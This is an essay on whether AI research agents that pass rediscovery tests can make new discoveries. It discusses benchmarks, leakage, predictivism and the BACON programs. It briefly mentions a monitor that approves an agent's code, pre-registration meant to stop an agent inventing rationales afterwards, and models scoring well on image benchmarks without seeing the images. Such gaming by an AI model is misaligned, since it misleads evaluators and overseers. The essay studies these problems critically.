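# Does rediscovering known results show that an automated alignment researcher can discover new ones?

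## Rediscovery tests and the automated alignment researcher

In a rediscovery test, an AI system must reach a known result that the testers have withheld from it. Researchers use these tests to judge AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can write code, run it and decide what to do next. These include automated alignment researchers, which are agents or teams of agents that propose, run and interpret experiments on how to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers want these agents to discover new results, and people have argued since the first discovery programs of the 1970s about whether rediscovering known results is evidence of that ability.

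### Alignment research and its automation

The UK AI Security Institute describes alignment as developing AI systems "that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Much of the research is experimental. A researcher might measure how often a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, train the chatbot in a new way and measure again. Other work is conceptual, and concerns what an aligned system would be and which measurements would identify one. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes both from a third type, the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt suggests that experimental work is the easiest to automate because it needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because researchers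 have no verifiable signal of progress.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI's reason was that current alignment techniques depend on human supervision, and humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Another reason is the shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, so every hour someone spends on a well-specified problem takes time away from vaguer and riskier ones.

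Laboratories also worry that alignment research will fall behind if it moves at human speed while agents speed up the work of making AI more capable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives this concern as a motive for the company's own experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, one that could set its own questions with less human input.

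*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes one working cycle of such an agent. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a ranking of what other agents have tried, searches the web, and picks one candidate idea. It writes the idea up as a short paper without results, which the system freezes before any training starts so that the agent cannot make up a rationale afterwards. Once a monitoring program has approved the code, the agent trains the target model, a separate evaluator scores it, and the result goes to a forum that the other agents can read. Other systems also let the agent choose what to measure, and require a full research report at the end.

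### Why evaluators turn to known results

Suppose an automated alignment researcher reports that a new training method makes models more honest. To check this, someone has to read the code, repeat the experiment, try the method on other models and look for a trivial explanation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say they based the rediscovery tests in *FIRE-Bench* on findings from published machine-learning papers because checking new findings can take laboratory work or large studies with human experts.

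Some ways of grading new work take fewer resources, but they have drawbacks. A second language model can review the agent's paper, but such reviewers have known limitations. Evaluators can also set an outcome-graded task, a research task that measures success with a score and needs no known answer. Wang and colleagues object that a single score gives little insight into the reasoning that produced it.

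In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to grade work on open questions directly, which took considerable labour because such questions have no reference answers. They recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions each follow-up would have to meet to succeed. An AI agent used this material to draft task descriptions and grading rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Lee and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary ones, so a paper could meet them all and still be wrong.

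Others have already done most of the work of checking a known result. Reviewers have examined the finding, other researchers may have built on it, and the grader only has to compare the automated researcher's answer with it.

Having a known answer is especially useful in alignment research because its results can be hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is any good. A team can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark and adjusting, but it cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out whether it will take harmful actions. It has to measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge what they imply, and Bowkis and colleagues argue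 that human judgement on such matters is often systematically wrong. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly worries that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than work where one can check whether a number went up or whether a hypothesis fits the data.

Known findings provide an answer key, which is rare in alignment research, but only clear-cut findings work well for this. Wang and colleagues kept only papers that make specific claims supported by a figure or table, and whose experiments run within 24 hours on modest hardware. Such a filter excludes most of the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

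### The steps of a rediscovery test

In an invented example of the procedure, researchers publish a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They report that a model endorses a user's wrong answer more often when the user claims to be an expert, that this effect is stronger in larger models, and that it disappears if the model must write down its own answer before seeing the user's.

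The evaluators choose this study and split its finding into those three claims. Together the claims are the target result, the known finding against which the evaluators will score the agent's output. They hide the paper, its conclusions and the design of its experiments from the agent, and they may also switch off web access so the agent can't look the study up. They give the agent a question ("How does what users say about themselves affect a model's willingness to correct them?"), several models of different sizes, a set of factual questions with answers, and a budget of computing time.

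The agent guesses that a user's profession, age and tone might affect how often a model endorses a wrong answer. It writes prompts that vary one of these at a time, gives a few thousand of them to each model and counts the endorsements. It does not think of having the model answer first. The agent reports that models agree more with users who claim expertise, that this effect grows with model size, that angry users get more agreement than calm ones, and that age makes no difference.

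Then comes the comparison. Two of the agent's four claims match the target result, so its precision is $P = 2/4$. It found two of the three target claims, so its recall is $R = 2/3$. Wang and colleagues combine the two numbers in their harmonic mean, the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The claim about angry users lowered the score, though it may be true and previously unnoticed. If so, it is the only discovery in the report. Wang and colleagues count any claim that the original paper does not support as a false positive. They separately track cases in which an agent took a different but valid experimental route, and say these are rare.

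Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, avoid the penalty for extra findings. They divide each paper's findings into about ten "sub-discoveries" before the agents start, and count the share that the final report states and backs with evidence. Extra findings don't raise this score either, so a discovery can't count as a success under either kind of score.

### Replication, rediscovery and discovery

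Replication means repeating a study whose method, and often whose result, the system already has. In the sycophancy example, the agent would receive the whole paper and have to write code that reproduces its numbers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built from 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, developed with the papers' authors, break the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. Replication is a serious test of engineering, but the agent knows what result it should reach. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system which knows that A leads to B can produce a convincing chain of steps between them without deriving anything.

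In a rediscovery test, the agent is given the question and some materials, and has to work out both the experiments and the conclusion. A prospective test uses a question whose answer nobody knows when the agent starts, as in discovery. Evaluators then have to do all the work of checking a new claim, which a rediscovery test avoids, and also find out whether somebody had the idea earlier.

If the known result is perfectly hidden from an agent, the agent cannot tell a rediscovery test from real research, which is the main attraction of the method. The philosopher Margaret Boden has terms that help describe this. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) calls an idea P-creative ("P" for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before, and H-creative ("H" for historical) if no one has had it before. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*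 (National Humanities Center, 2010) gives the example of a child who comes up with an idea that has been in textbooks for years. The child is not necessarily less creative because someone else had the idea first.

A rediscovery test can show P-creativity at most, because somebody has already had the target idea. Boden likewise writes that programs such as BACON, which re-derived old scientific laws, aim "merely for P-creativity".

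Boden still thinks researchers must study P-creativity, because H-creative ideas are P-creative ideas that happen to come first. She compares this to tennis, where one must understand how an ordinary player manages on a municipal court before one can understand how Wimbledon champions play. This is a decent argument for studying rediscovery, but it is weaker as an argument about any particular system. Studying rediscovery may be the way to understand discovery, but that does not show that a system that can rediscover known results can also discover new ones.

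### How the answer can reach the system

Even P-creativity requires that the idea be new to the system, and testers often cannot be sure that it is. Leakage occurs when information about the target result reaches the system, whether through its training text, the data the testers chose, the variables, the wording of the question or the tuning of the program. The problem is older than language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of machine-learning papers, with overoptimistic results.

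Memorisation is leakage through training text, where the model recalls the target result instead of finding it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that just stopping models from writing the name of a famous algorithm reduced their rate of recovering it by 19–39%. This suggests memorisation, because a model working out the algorithm from first principles should have little need for its name.

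Testers usually guard against memorisation by choosing results published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. But they can still give away information about the result in the task they write.

Much of the knowledge that designers put into a rediscovery test enters through the representation, meaning the variables, concepts and operations they use to state the problem. In the sycophancy example, the question mentions what users say about themselves. Somebody who did not know the result might have spent months studying the topic or length of the conversation. With this wording, the agent does not have to do that search.

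In some discoveries, finding the right representation is most of the achievement. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, so searching among strings could never produce a ring, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to change that assumption. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the related point that predictive models in science generally work on a problem humans have defined, in a representation humans have fixed.

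### Competence and discovery

People draw two conclusions when a system passes a rediscovery test. The first is that it is competent at research, meaning it can turn a question into experiments, run them and interpret the results correctly. The second is that it can discover results that nobody knows yet.

Memorisation undermines both the claim that the agent is competent and the claim that it can make discoveries. Help from the wording of the question weakens the claim about competence less, if at all. Many competent scientists spend their careers on questions that a supervisor framed for them, so an agent that solves a well-framed problem has still shown competence. But such help is a serious flaw in evidence for discovery, because no one can choose the variables with the answer in mind when the answer is still unknown.

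Du and Chung say their system can both recover scientific findings and make new discoveries. They base the claim about new discoveries on two further tasks, for which they had picked no paper to hide from the system, rather than on rediscovery alone. Zhao and colleagues are more cautious. They treat reinvention as a prerequisite for innovation and a model's recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on its ability to innovate, so a low rate is evidence against that ability, but a high rate does not establish it.

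Competence alone would be useful to a laboratory, which could hand over well-specified experiments and keep its own researchers for the vaguer problems. Wen and colleagues want this division of labour. The plan OpenAI announced in 2023 requires more than competence. The company said at the time that nobody had a solution for controlling a superintelligent system, so an automated researcher would have had no known answer to rediscover.

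## What a rediscovery can show in theory

Suppose an agent passes a rediscovery test, and its developers conclude that it can find results nobody knows yet. They are making several assumptions:

- The agent worked the result out. It did not recall it or pick it up from the way the testers set the task.
- Its method tends to produce true results, so the match was not luck.
- Open problems resemble the solved one closely enough for the method to work on them too.
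- When the agent does find something new, somebody can tell it apart from the false and trivial claims in the same report.

A system can get a high score without even doing the task. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which models got top scores on chest X-ray question benchmarks without receiving any images. The paper treats this as a failure of construct validity, which is whether a high score reflects the ability the testers want to measure.

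### How much a pass should change the estimate

The value of a pass depends on how often a system that cannot discover anything would pass the same test. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $D$ be the claim that the system can discover new results, and $P(D)$ the probability that someone gives this claim before the test. After a pass, the probability should be

$$P(D \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{pass} \mid D)\,P(D) + P(\text{pass} \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}$$

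The following numbers are illustrative. A laboratory starts with $P(D) = 0.3$. It expects a system to pass 70% of the time if it can discover new results and 10% of the time if it cannot. A pass then gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.21}{0.28} = 0.75$$

Now suppose that the answer leaks. Both kinds of system pass more often, but the incapable one's pass rate rises more because it can now recall an answer it could not have worked out. If the pass rates rise to 90% for capable systems and 60% for incapable ones, a pass raises the probability that the system is capable from 0.3 to only $0.27/0.69 \approx 0.39$. A failure lowers it to $0.03/0.31 \approx 0.10$.

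| Illustrative case | Pass rate if it can discover | Pass rate if it cannot | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Leakage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Even chance of leakage | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Leakage greatly weakens a pass as evidence and slightly strengthens a failure. Without leakage, a pass multiplies the odds that the system can discover new results by 7, and a failure divides them by 3. With leakage, a pass multiplies them by only 1.5, while a failure divides them by 4. A capable system with the answer within reach should hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the system isn't capable. Models have fallen short on research tasks even when they already knew of the method that would solve them. Zhao and colleagues similarly view a model's recovery rate as a rough ceiling on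 its ability to innovate.

However, agents also fail because the code crashed, the budget ran out or the grader missed a correct answer. The more often this happens to capable systems, the less a failure counts as evidence that a system is incapable.

On these numbers, it takes five independent leaky passes to match the evidence from one clean pass. The passes probably aren't independent, since a model that has memorised one well-known paper has probably memorised others, so running more tests helps even less than this ratio suggests.

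In practice, testers rarely know which row of the table applies to their test. Wang and colleagues note that a paper's publication date is a poor guide to whether a model trained on it, and that newer papers may also differ in difficulty. They therefore compared agents' scores on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, within each level of difficulty. They found no strong sign of memorisation, but say this does not rule it out. They also argue that an agent that has seen the paper must still write correct code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of competence, but a weaker defence of it as a measure of discovery, because an agent that remembers the conclusion knows which experiment to run.

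*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must recover scientific conclusions from fixed datasets, makes a narrower claim. It can show that the source papers' conclusions never entered the agent's workspace, but not that the underlying model was never trained on those papers. It also does not treat a high score as a real-world first discovery.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about a closely related question, whether a fact supports a theory less if the theorist used it to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the usual definitions. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that data support a hypothesis more when it predicts them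 than when it accommodates them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate back to William Whewell, who thought that if a theory predicted a surprising result, it could not have done so by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Early predictivists, including Karl Popper, counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. The strength of the evidence then depends on when people happened to discover the fact. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so it would not count as novel, even though he did not use it to construct general relativity.

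Elie Zahar took the Mercury case as an example of what philosophers now call use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, however old the fact is. John Worrall developed the idea with an example from optics. The wave theory of light leaves the wavelength of each colour as a free parameter. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the pattern of light and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from it. With that wavelength, the theory fits the bands, but the bands support this version of the theory only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the theory, with its wavelength already fixed, then correctly predicts the result of a one-slit experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself.

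Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain why predicting data can support a theory more than accommodating it does. Measurements contain random error, and a theory that fits the data too closely fits the error as well as the pattern, so it will predict new data badly. In their example, Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing a theory. Penny Predictor sees part of the same data, proposes a theory, and then predicts the rest accurately. If nobody can inspect the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers, because a theory that overfitted the first part would probably have predicted the rest badly.

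If both theories are open to inspection, one can score them directly with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the version of model $M$ that fits the data best, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A better fit raises the score, and more parameters lower it. Once the scores are known, Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters how either scientist reached her theory.

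Others deny that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes called this value "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the prediction, strengthens the hypothesis. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the extreme view that data used to form a hypothesis never support it. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The hypothesis came from the data, and the data also support it very well.

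Much of the dispute is about whether prediction is better in itself. Dellsén rejects this view, known as strong predictivism, because it gives mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came about. Weak predictivism is the weaker claim that successful prediction is a sign of something else worth having, such as a theory free of overfitting. Even some opponents of predictivism accept versions of this claim. It is enough for judging a discovery program, because there we only need to know what a success indicates about the program.

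Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gives the version that applies most directly, because it concerns how reliable the method that produced a hypothesis is. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reads them back and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down 100 outcomes in advance, and the first 99 turn out right. Most people think the first person's guess about the last toss has a probability of one half and the second person's a probability near one. The second person evidently has some way of predicting tosses, but reading back a record is no evidence of such an ability. Maher derives the same conclusion from Bayes' rule, on assumptions that include real uncertainty about whether the method is reliable. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, replies that whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first still plays no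 significant part, and that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

Maher's coin example is convincing because a guesser has a $(1/2)^{99}$ chance of getting 99 tosses right. Rediscovery tests are rarely that hard to pass by guessing. If a question has five plausible answers, a guesser passes one time in five, so a pass raises the odds that a method is reliable rather than guessing by at most a factor of five, even if a reliable method always passes.

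### Programs whose builders knew the answer

When this debate is applied to a discovery program, the theory is the claim that the program can discover laws, and the evidence is the law it rediscovered. The free parameters are the builders' choices of variables, data and permitted operations. If the builders adjusted these until the program produced the law, the rediscovery supports their program only conditionally, and they need some other reason to think that this kind of search finds laws. Critics of BACON made a similar charge about its data.

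Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, examine STAHLp, a program that its designers offered as a model of the discovery of oxygen. It starts from two beliefs about mercury and its calx (the powder formed by heating mercury in air), and revises them when they lead to a contradiction. Battleday and Gershman object that eighteenth-century chemists had many more observations than these two, some of them inconsistent. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could combine chemically with other substances, yet the program treats a gas like any other substance. It also detects contradictions by looking for reactions with nothing on one side. This assumes the conservation of mass, which Lavoisier had to turn into a working tool before such equations were useful.

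The philosopher Roger White compares a theorist aiming at the truth to an archer aiming at a target. Both can be more or less reliable. If the theorist designed the theory to fit a fact, the fit is no evidence that the theorist is reliable. The same problem applies to STAHLp, because people who already knew the results did much of the work of steering it toward them.

Builders can argue that they knew the result but did not use it. On Worrall's mature view, the test is whether the theorist *needed* the fact to reach the theory. If someone ignorant of the law would have chosen the same variables and operations for reasons available at the time, the rediscovery counts in full. The builders can support this defence by running the program, unchanged, on laws they did not have in mind when they wrote it.

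Hitchcock and Sober's argument suggests why a rediscovery is harder to interpret when a language model makes it. Someone can read a small program and see how much of it is specific to one law, so what its builders knew hardly matters. Nobody can read a large language model this way, so an evaluator has to rely on its history, including what was in its training data and how often the developers revised the agent's instructions after seeing its scores on the same test.

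### Known results are a selected sample

Even if nothing leaks and the builders knew nothing of the results, the targets still differ from open problems in that somebody has already solved them. Unlike someone starting on an open question, the testers know that an answer exists, that researchers can reach it with roughly the equipment they are supplying, and that people thought it worth publishing.

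Du and Chung, for example, built their three rediscovery tasks from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had chosen for oral presentation. They gave the agents each paper's main research question and what they needed to investigate it, including a trained model in two of the three cases. The agents therefore did not have to work through the questions that led nowhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent solves 60% of its rediscovery tasks, and that one in ten of the open questions a laboratory might give it has an answer within reach. If the agent also solves 60% of those, it will answer 6% of all the open questions.

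For the other nine in ten, the right report would often be that there is no effect or that the experiment is inconclusive. King notes that scientific publishing often suppresses negative results because it rewards novelty, so an answer key drawn from published papers will contain few of them. An agent that always reports an effect could do well on such a key but would do badly in a laboratory, where researchers must also decide when to give up or state the problem differently.

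Battleday and Gershman argue that choosing the problem is central to science. They call solving a well-specified problem the "easy problem", although it may take enormous effort, and formulating it the "hard problem". In their view, great scientists are more often "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems" than the reverse, and even a first-year graduate student has to decide what to work on. A rediscovery test with a broad question can leave some of the formulation to the agent. Du and Chung's agents recovered 75.8% and 70.4% of the findings on the two tasks that supplied a trained model, but only 41.9% on the third, where they had to train their own networks and were freer to choose what to study. There they often drifted into improving the networks' memory, which had a clear score, and neglected the mechanisms that the original paper explained. Three tasks are too few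 to isolate the cause, but one would expect such a drop if a well-prepared problem leaves the agent less to do.

The choice of results can also make a test too hard. The results in papers that win a conference's highest honours are harder to find than the answers to many open questions a laboratory wants answered, some of which are open only because nobody has had time for them. A low rediscovery rate on famous results could therefore underestimate an agent's usefulness on routine work.

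### One match among twenty claims

Suppose an agent's report makes 20 claims, and one of them matches the target result. If the score is the share of the target that the agent found, the agent gets full marks. The $F_1$ score that Wang and colleagues use would be only about 0.10, because precision is 1/20 and recall is 1. But under either score, the grader uses the answer key to find the matching claim.

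An open question has no answer key, so if the same agent produces the same 20 claims, someone has to check them to find the true one. If each check takes a researcher two weeks, checking all 20 takes 40 weeks. The checks will also make mistakes. Suppose only one of the 20 claims is true, and a check accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. On average, the checks will accept 0.8 true claims and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of the accepted claims will be false. The agent is as good as it was in the rediscovery test, where the true claim could be found by comparing all 20 with the answer key.

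Statisticians know a version of this problem. In 1959, Leslie Kish discussed a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting (Stanford Encyclopedia). It found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons a few were likely to appear by chance. If an agent runs 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) warns that the problem grows when a system uses earlier results to choose what to try next, as research agents do.

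How much this matters depends on how hard it is to check a result. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery by AI, contrasts formal mathematics with science at the frontier. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, so it can discard 19 bad proofs and keep the good one without human help. Testing a scientific hypothesis may take years of experiments or require an instrument that does not exist yet. So the step from one match in 20 to a usable discovery is small for an agent that writes formal proofs.

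On their two tasks without a hidden paper, Du and Chung had to screen the agents' output by hand for potentially interesting findings, compare these with related work, and validate the promising ones. They also asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 research proposals from the agents that did not overlap with that paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused too much on minor details. This is one person's view, and authors may favour the directions they chose themselves, but it suggests that most of the output that a rediscovery score does not count would burden whoever had to read it.

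### The case for the inference

People often judge ability by past performance on similar problems. If a new student solves an already solved problem without help, the supervisor has good reason to expect more from that student on an open one, though the student may still fail. Similarly, if a test really hides the answer from the agent, there is no obvious reason why the agent's methods should stop working when nobody knows the answer.

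Maher's historical example supports this. In 1871 Mendeleev predicted three undiscovered elements from gaps in the periodic table, and chemists were sceptical. After the first two were discovered, they expected the third to be found too. Maher argues that the extra data cannot explain their change of mind, since two more elements added little to the 62 already in the table, and that the successes had instead shown that looking for patterns among the elements was a reliable method. Mendeleev made his predictions before the elements were discovered, but the argument requires only that the answers did not influence the method. A rediscovery test without leakage meets that condition.

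Known targets also have practical advantages. Evaluators can run dozens of rediscovery tests and estimate a success rate, while a prospective test may take months to settle. Dellsén points out that when data existed before a hypothesis, nobody can have fabricated them to suit it. Similarly, an agent cannot change the target result by inventing data, because other researchers have already established it.

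Some systems have both reproduced existing findings and made new ones. *Kosmos* (2025) lists seven runs of an AI research system of the same name. Two reproduced findings that were either unpublished or had appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff, and another made what the paper describes as a clinically relevant discovery new to human researchers. In one of Du and Chung's tasks without a hidden paper, the agents matched findings that another team published after the agents' knowledge cutoff, then found what was, to Du and Chung's knowledge, a new way to repair a failed training run. These cases show that one system can do both, but not how often a system that can rediscover results can also discover new ones.

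It is hard to decide which problems are "of the same kind". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites contradictory results on two similar benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, and infers that at least one of them does not measure the intended ability well. If scores do not carry over between two similar tests, we cannot assume that they carry over to open research. King, who accepts rediscovery as evidence of competence but not of scientific creativity, would look at how far an ability transfers. In King's view, applying the same search procedure to new parameters is weaker evidence of generality than recognising that a new problem needs a different representation or experimental strategy. By that standard, an agent that recovered results from several unrelated fields, and had to choose the variables itself each time, would support the inference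 much better than one that recovered many results of a single type.

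## Equation-finding programs and the charge that their data contained the answer

BACON is a family of programs that search tables of measurements for formulas. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon developed it from the late 1970s and named it after Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could uncover laws by generalizing methodically from observations. The programs recovered several famous laws of physics and chemistry. Critics replied that people had already done the hard part before the programs received the data.

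### Three rules and three planets

The basic version compares two columns of numbers, $X$ and $Y$. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three rules:

- If the values of $X$ are nearly constant, propose that $X$ always has this value.
- If $X$ rises as $Y$ rises, work out the ratio $X/Y$.
- If $X$ rises as $Y$ falls, work out the product $XY$.

Each ratio or product becomes a new column, which the program treats like a measured one. It can therefore form products of ratios, ratios of products and so on, until it reaches a constant column.

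Kepler's third law says that $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet, where $D$ is the planet's average distance from the Sun and $P$ is the time it takes to go round. BACON's authors demonstrated the rediscovery on three imaginary planets, with numbers they had chosen to fit the law exactly:

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
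| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON divides one by the other. The ratio $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This product rises as $D/P$ falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets $D^3/P^2$. Every value is now 1, and the program proposes that $D^3/P^2$ is constant.

BACON's rules don't mention planets, and nobody told the program to try squares or cubes, but the search for Kepler's law is short. In *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt BACON with a cap on the complexity of its formulas. The lowest cap that still allows Kepler's law leaves only ten possible relations, and a program with no rules of thumb could have checked them all.

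### What the later versions added

Real laws often involve more than two quantities. BACON.3 handled these by running a series of experiments, varying one quantity at a time and using the results of each stage as data for the next. Langley (1979) reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the program could also identify and ignore irrelevant variables.

BACON.4 could invent new quantities as well. Its best example is a law that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black found in about 1760. When two liquids at different temperatures come into contact, they settle at a temperature

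$$T_f = \frac{c_1M_1T_1 + c_2M_2T_2}{c_1M_1 + c_2M_2}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the starting temperatures, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the masses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the specific heats, which measure how much heat it takes to warm a given mass of each liquid.

BACON.4 starts with water in both containers. It varies $T_2$, keeps everything else fixed and finds a straight line, $T_f = aT_2 + b$. It repeats this for several values of $T_1$ and finds that the slope $a$ stays the same and $b$ is proportional to $T_1$. It then varies the two masses in the same way, one after the other.

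The liquids are harder to handle because the program can't multiply by a name like "mercury". BACON.4 therefore makes up a number for each liquid and sets it from one of the slopes it has already fitted. At first these numbers fit by definition. The program then replaces the water in the first container with mercury and finds that the same numbers still work, which was not guaranteed. The numbers are the liquids' specific heats (1.0 for water, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury), which were not in the data given to the program.

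| Program | What it added | Laws it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.1 | The three rules, for two variables | Kepler's third law |
| BACON.3 | Several variables, linked experiments | Ideal gas law, Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law, Galileo's laws for the pendulum and constant acceleration |
| BACON.4 | Invented properties such as specific heat | Sine law of refraction, Black's law, Gay-Lussac's law of combining volumes, Cannizzaro's relative atomic weights |
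| BACON.5 | The expectation that a law treats similar objects alike | Black's law, with a full derivation |
| FAHRENHEIT, a successor by Zytkow | The range in which a law holds, other orders of varying the quantities | Black's law, with its limits |

### The charge of hindsight

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that BACON leaves out high-level perception, the process by which people make sense of raw information and decide how to represent it. In their main passage on the program, which Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they argued that Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations, so the neat tables given to BACON suggest that its developers were "inadvertently guilty" of hindsight. They added that the program works only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data" and faces none of the problems that Kepler, Galileo and Ohm had.

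Kepler's false starts show how much the table leaves out. In 1595 he decided that the sizes of the planets' orbits came from the five regular solids, nested inside one another. In 1599 he calculated the orbits from musical proportions, which put Mars at 1.505 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, against an observed 1.520. To Kepler, solids and musical intervals were as relevant as periods, but a table with only $D$ and $P$ already excludes them.

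A natural defence is that choosing the representation is a separate job, which another program could do before BACON starts. But Chalmers and colleagues argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so no module could supply finished representations to a program like BACON.

They made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies between two descriptions. In their reply, *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, its developers Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) agree that building representations and using them affect each other, but think the two processes take turns and that each is worth studying on its own. They also dispute the facts, saying that their descriptions usually contain irrelevant and misleading material and that some came from other programs that had produced them for different purposes.

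Their example is PHINEAS, a program that uses their engine as one component. PHINEAS had no theory of heat. Given a description of a hot brick cooling in water, it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found a liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. It then constructed a new process in which temperature took the place of pressure. Here the analogy helped to build the representation, so the two jobs interacted but were still separable.

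This is a good answer to the claim about principle, but a weaker defense of BACON's actual runs. Although BACON.3 could discard irrelevant variables, BACON's developers prepared the tables themselves and knew which law the program should find.

### Checking the tables against history

*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* claims that BACON.4 faced "the same sorts of empirical data" that physicists and chemists had at the time. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer checked two cases, the sine law of refraction and Kepler's third law.

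Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the sine law says that the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction are always in the same ratio. BACON.4 received a table that already listed the sines, so one division was enough to find the law. Its developers admitted that they "simply told the system to examine the sines", and promised that a later version would reach them in a subtler way. BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle. Heeffer points out that the ratio of those lengths is the sine.

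The numbers can't have come from an experiment either. They describe light travelling between a vacuum and a liquid, and nobody could experiment with a vacuum when the law was discovered. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, three sines are greater than 1, which is impossible.

Ptolemy's second-century tables were the main authority on refraction for hundreds of years. The last row below gives the angles that the sine law predicts for water, using the modern refractive index of 1.33.

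| Angle in air | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle in water, Ptolemy | 8.0° | 15.5° | 22.5° | 29.0° | 35.0° | 40.5° | 45.5° | 50.0° |
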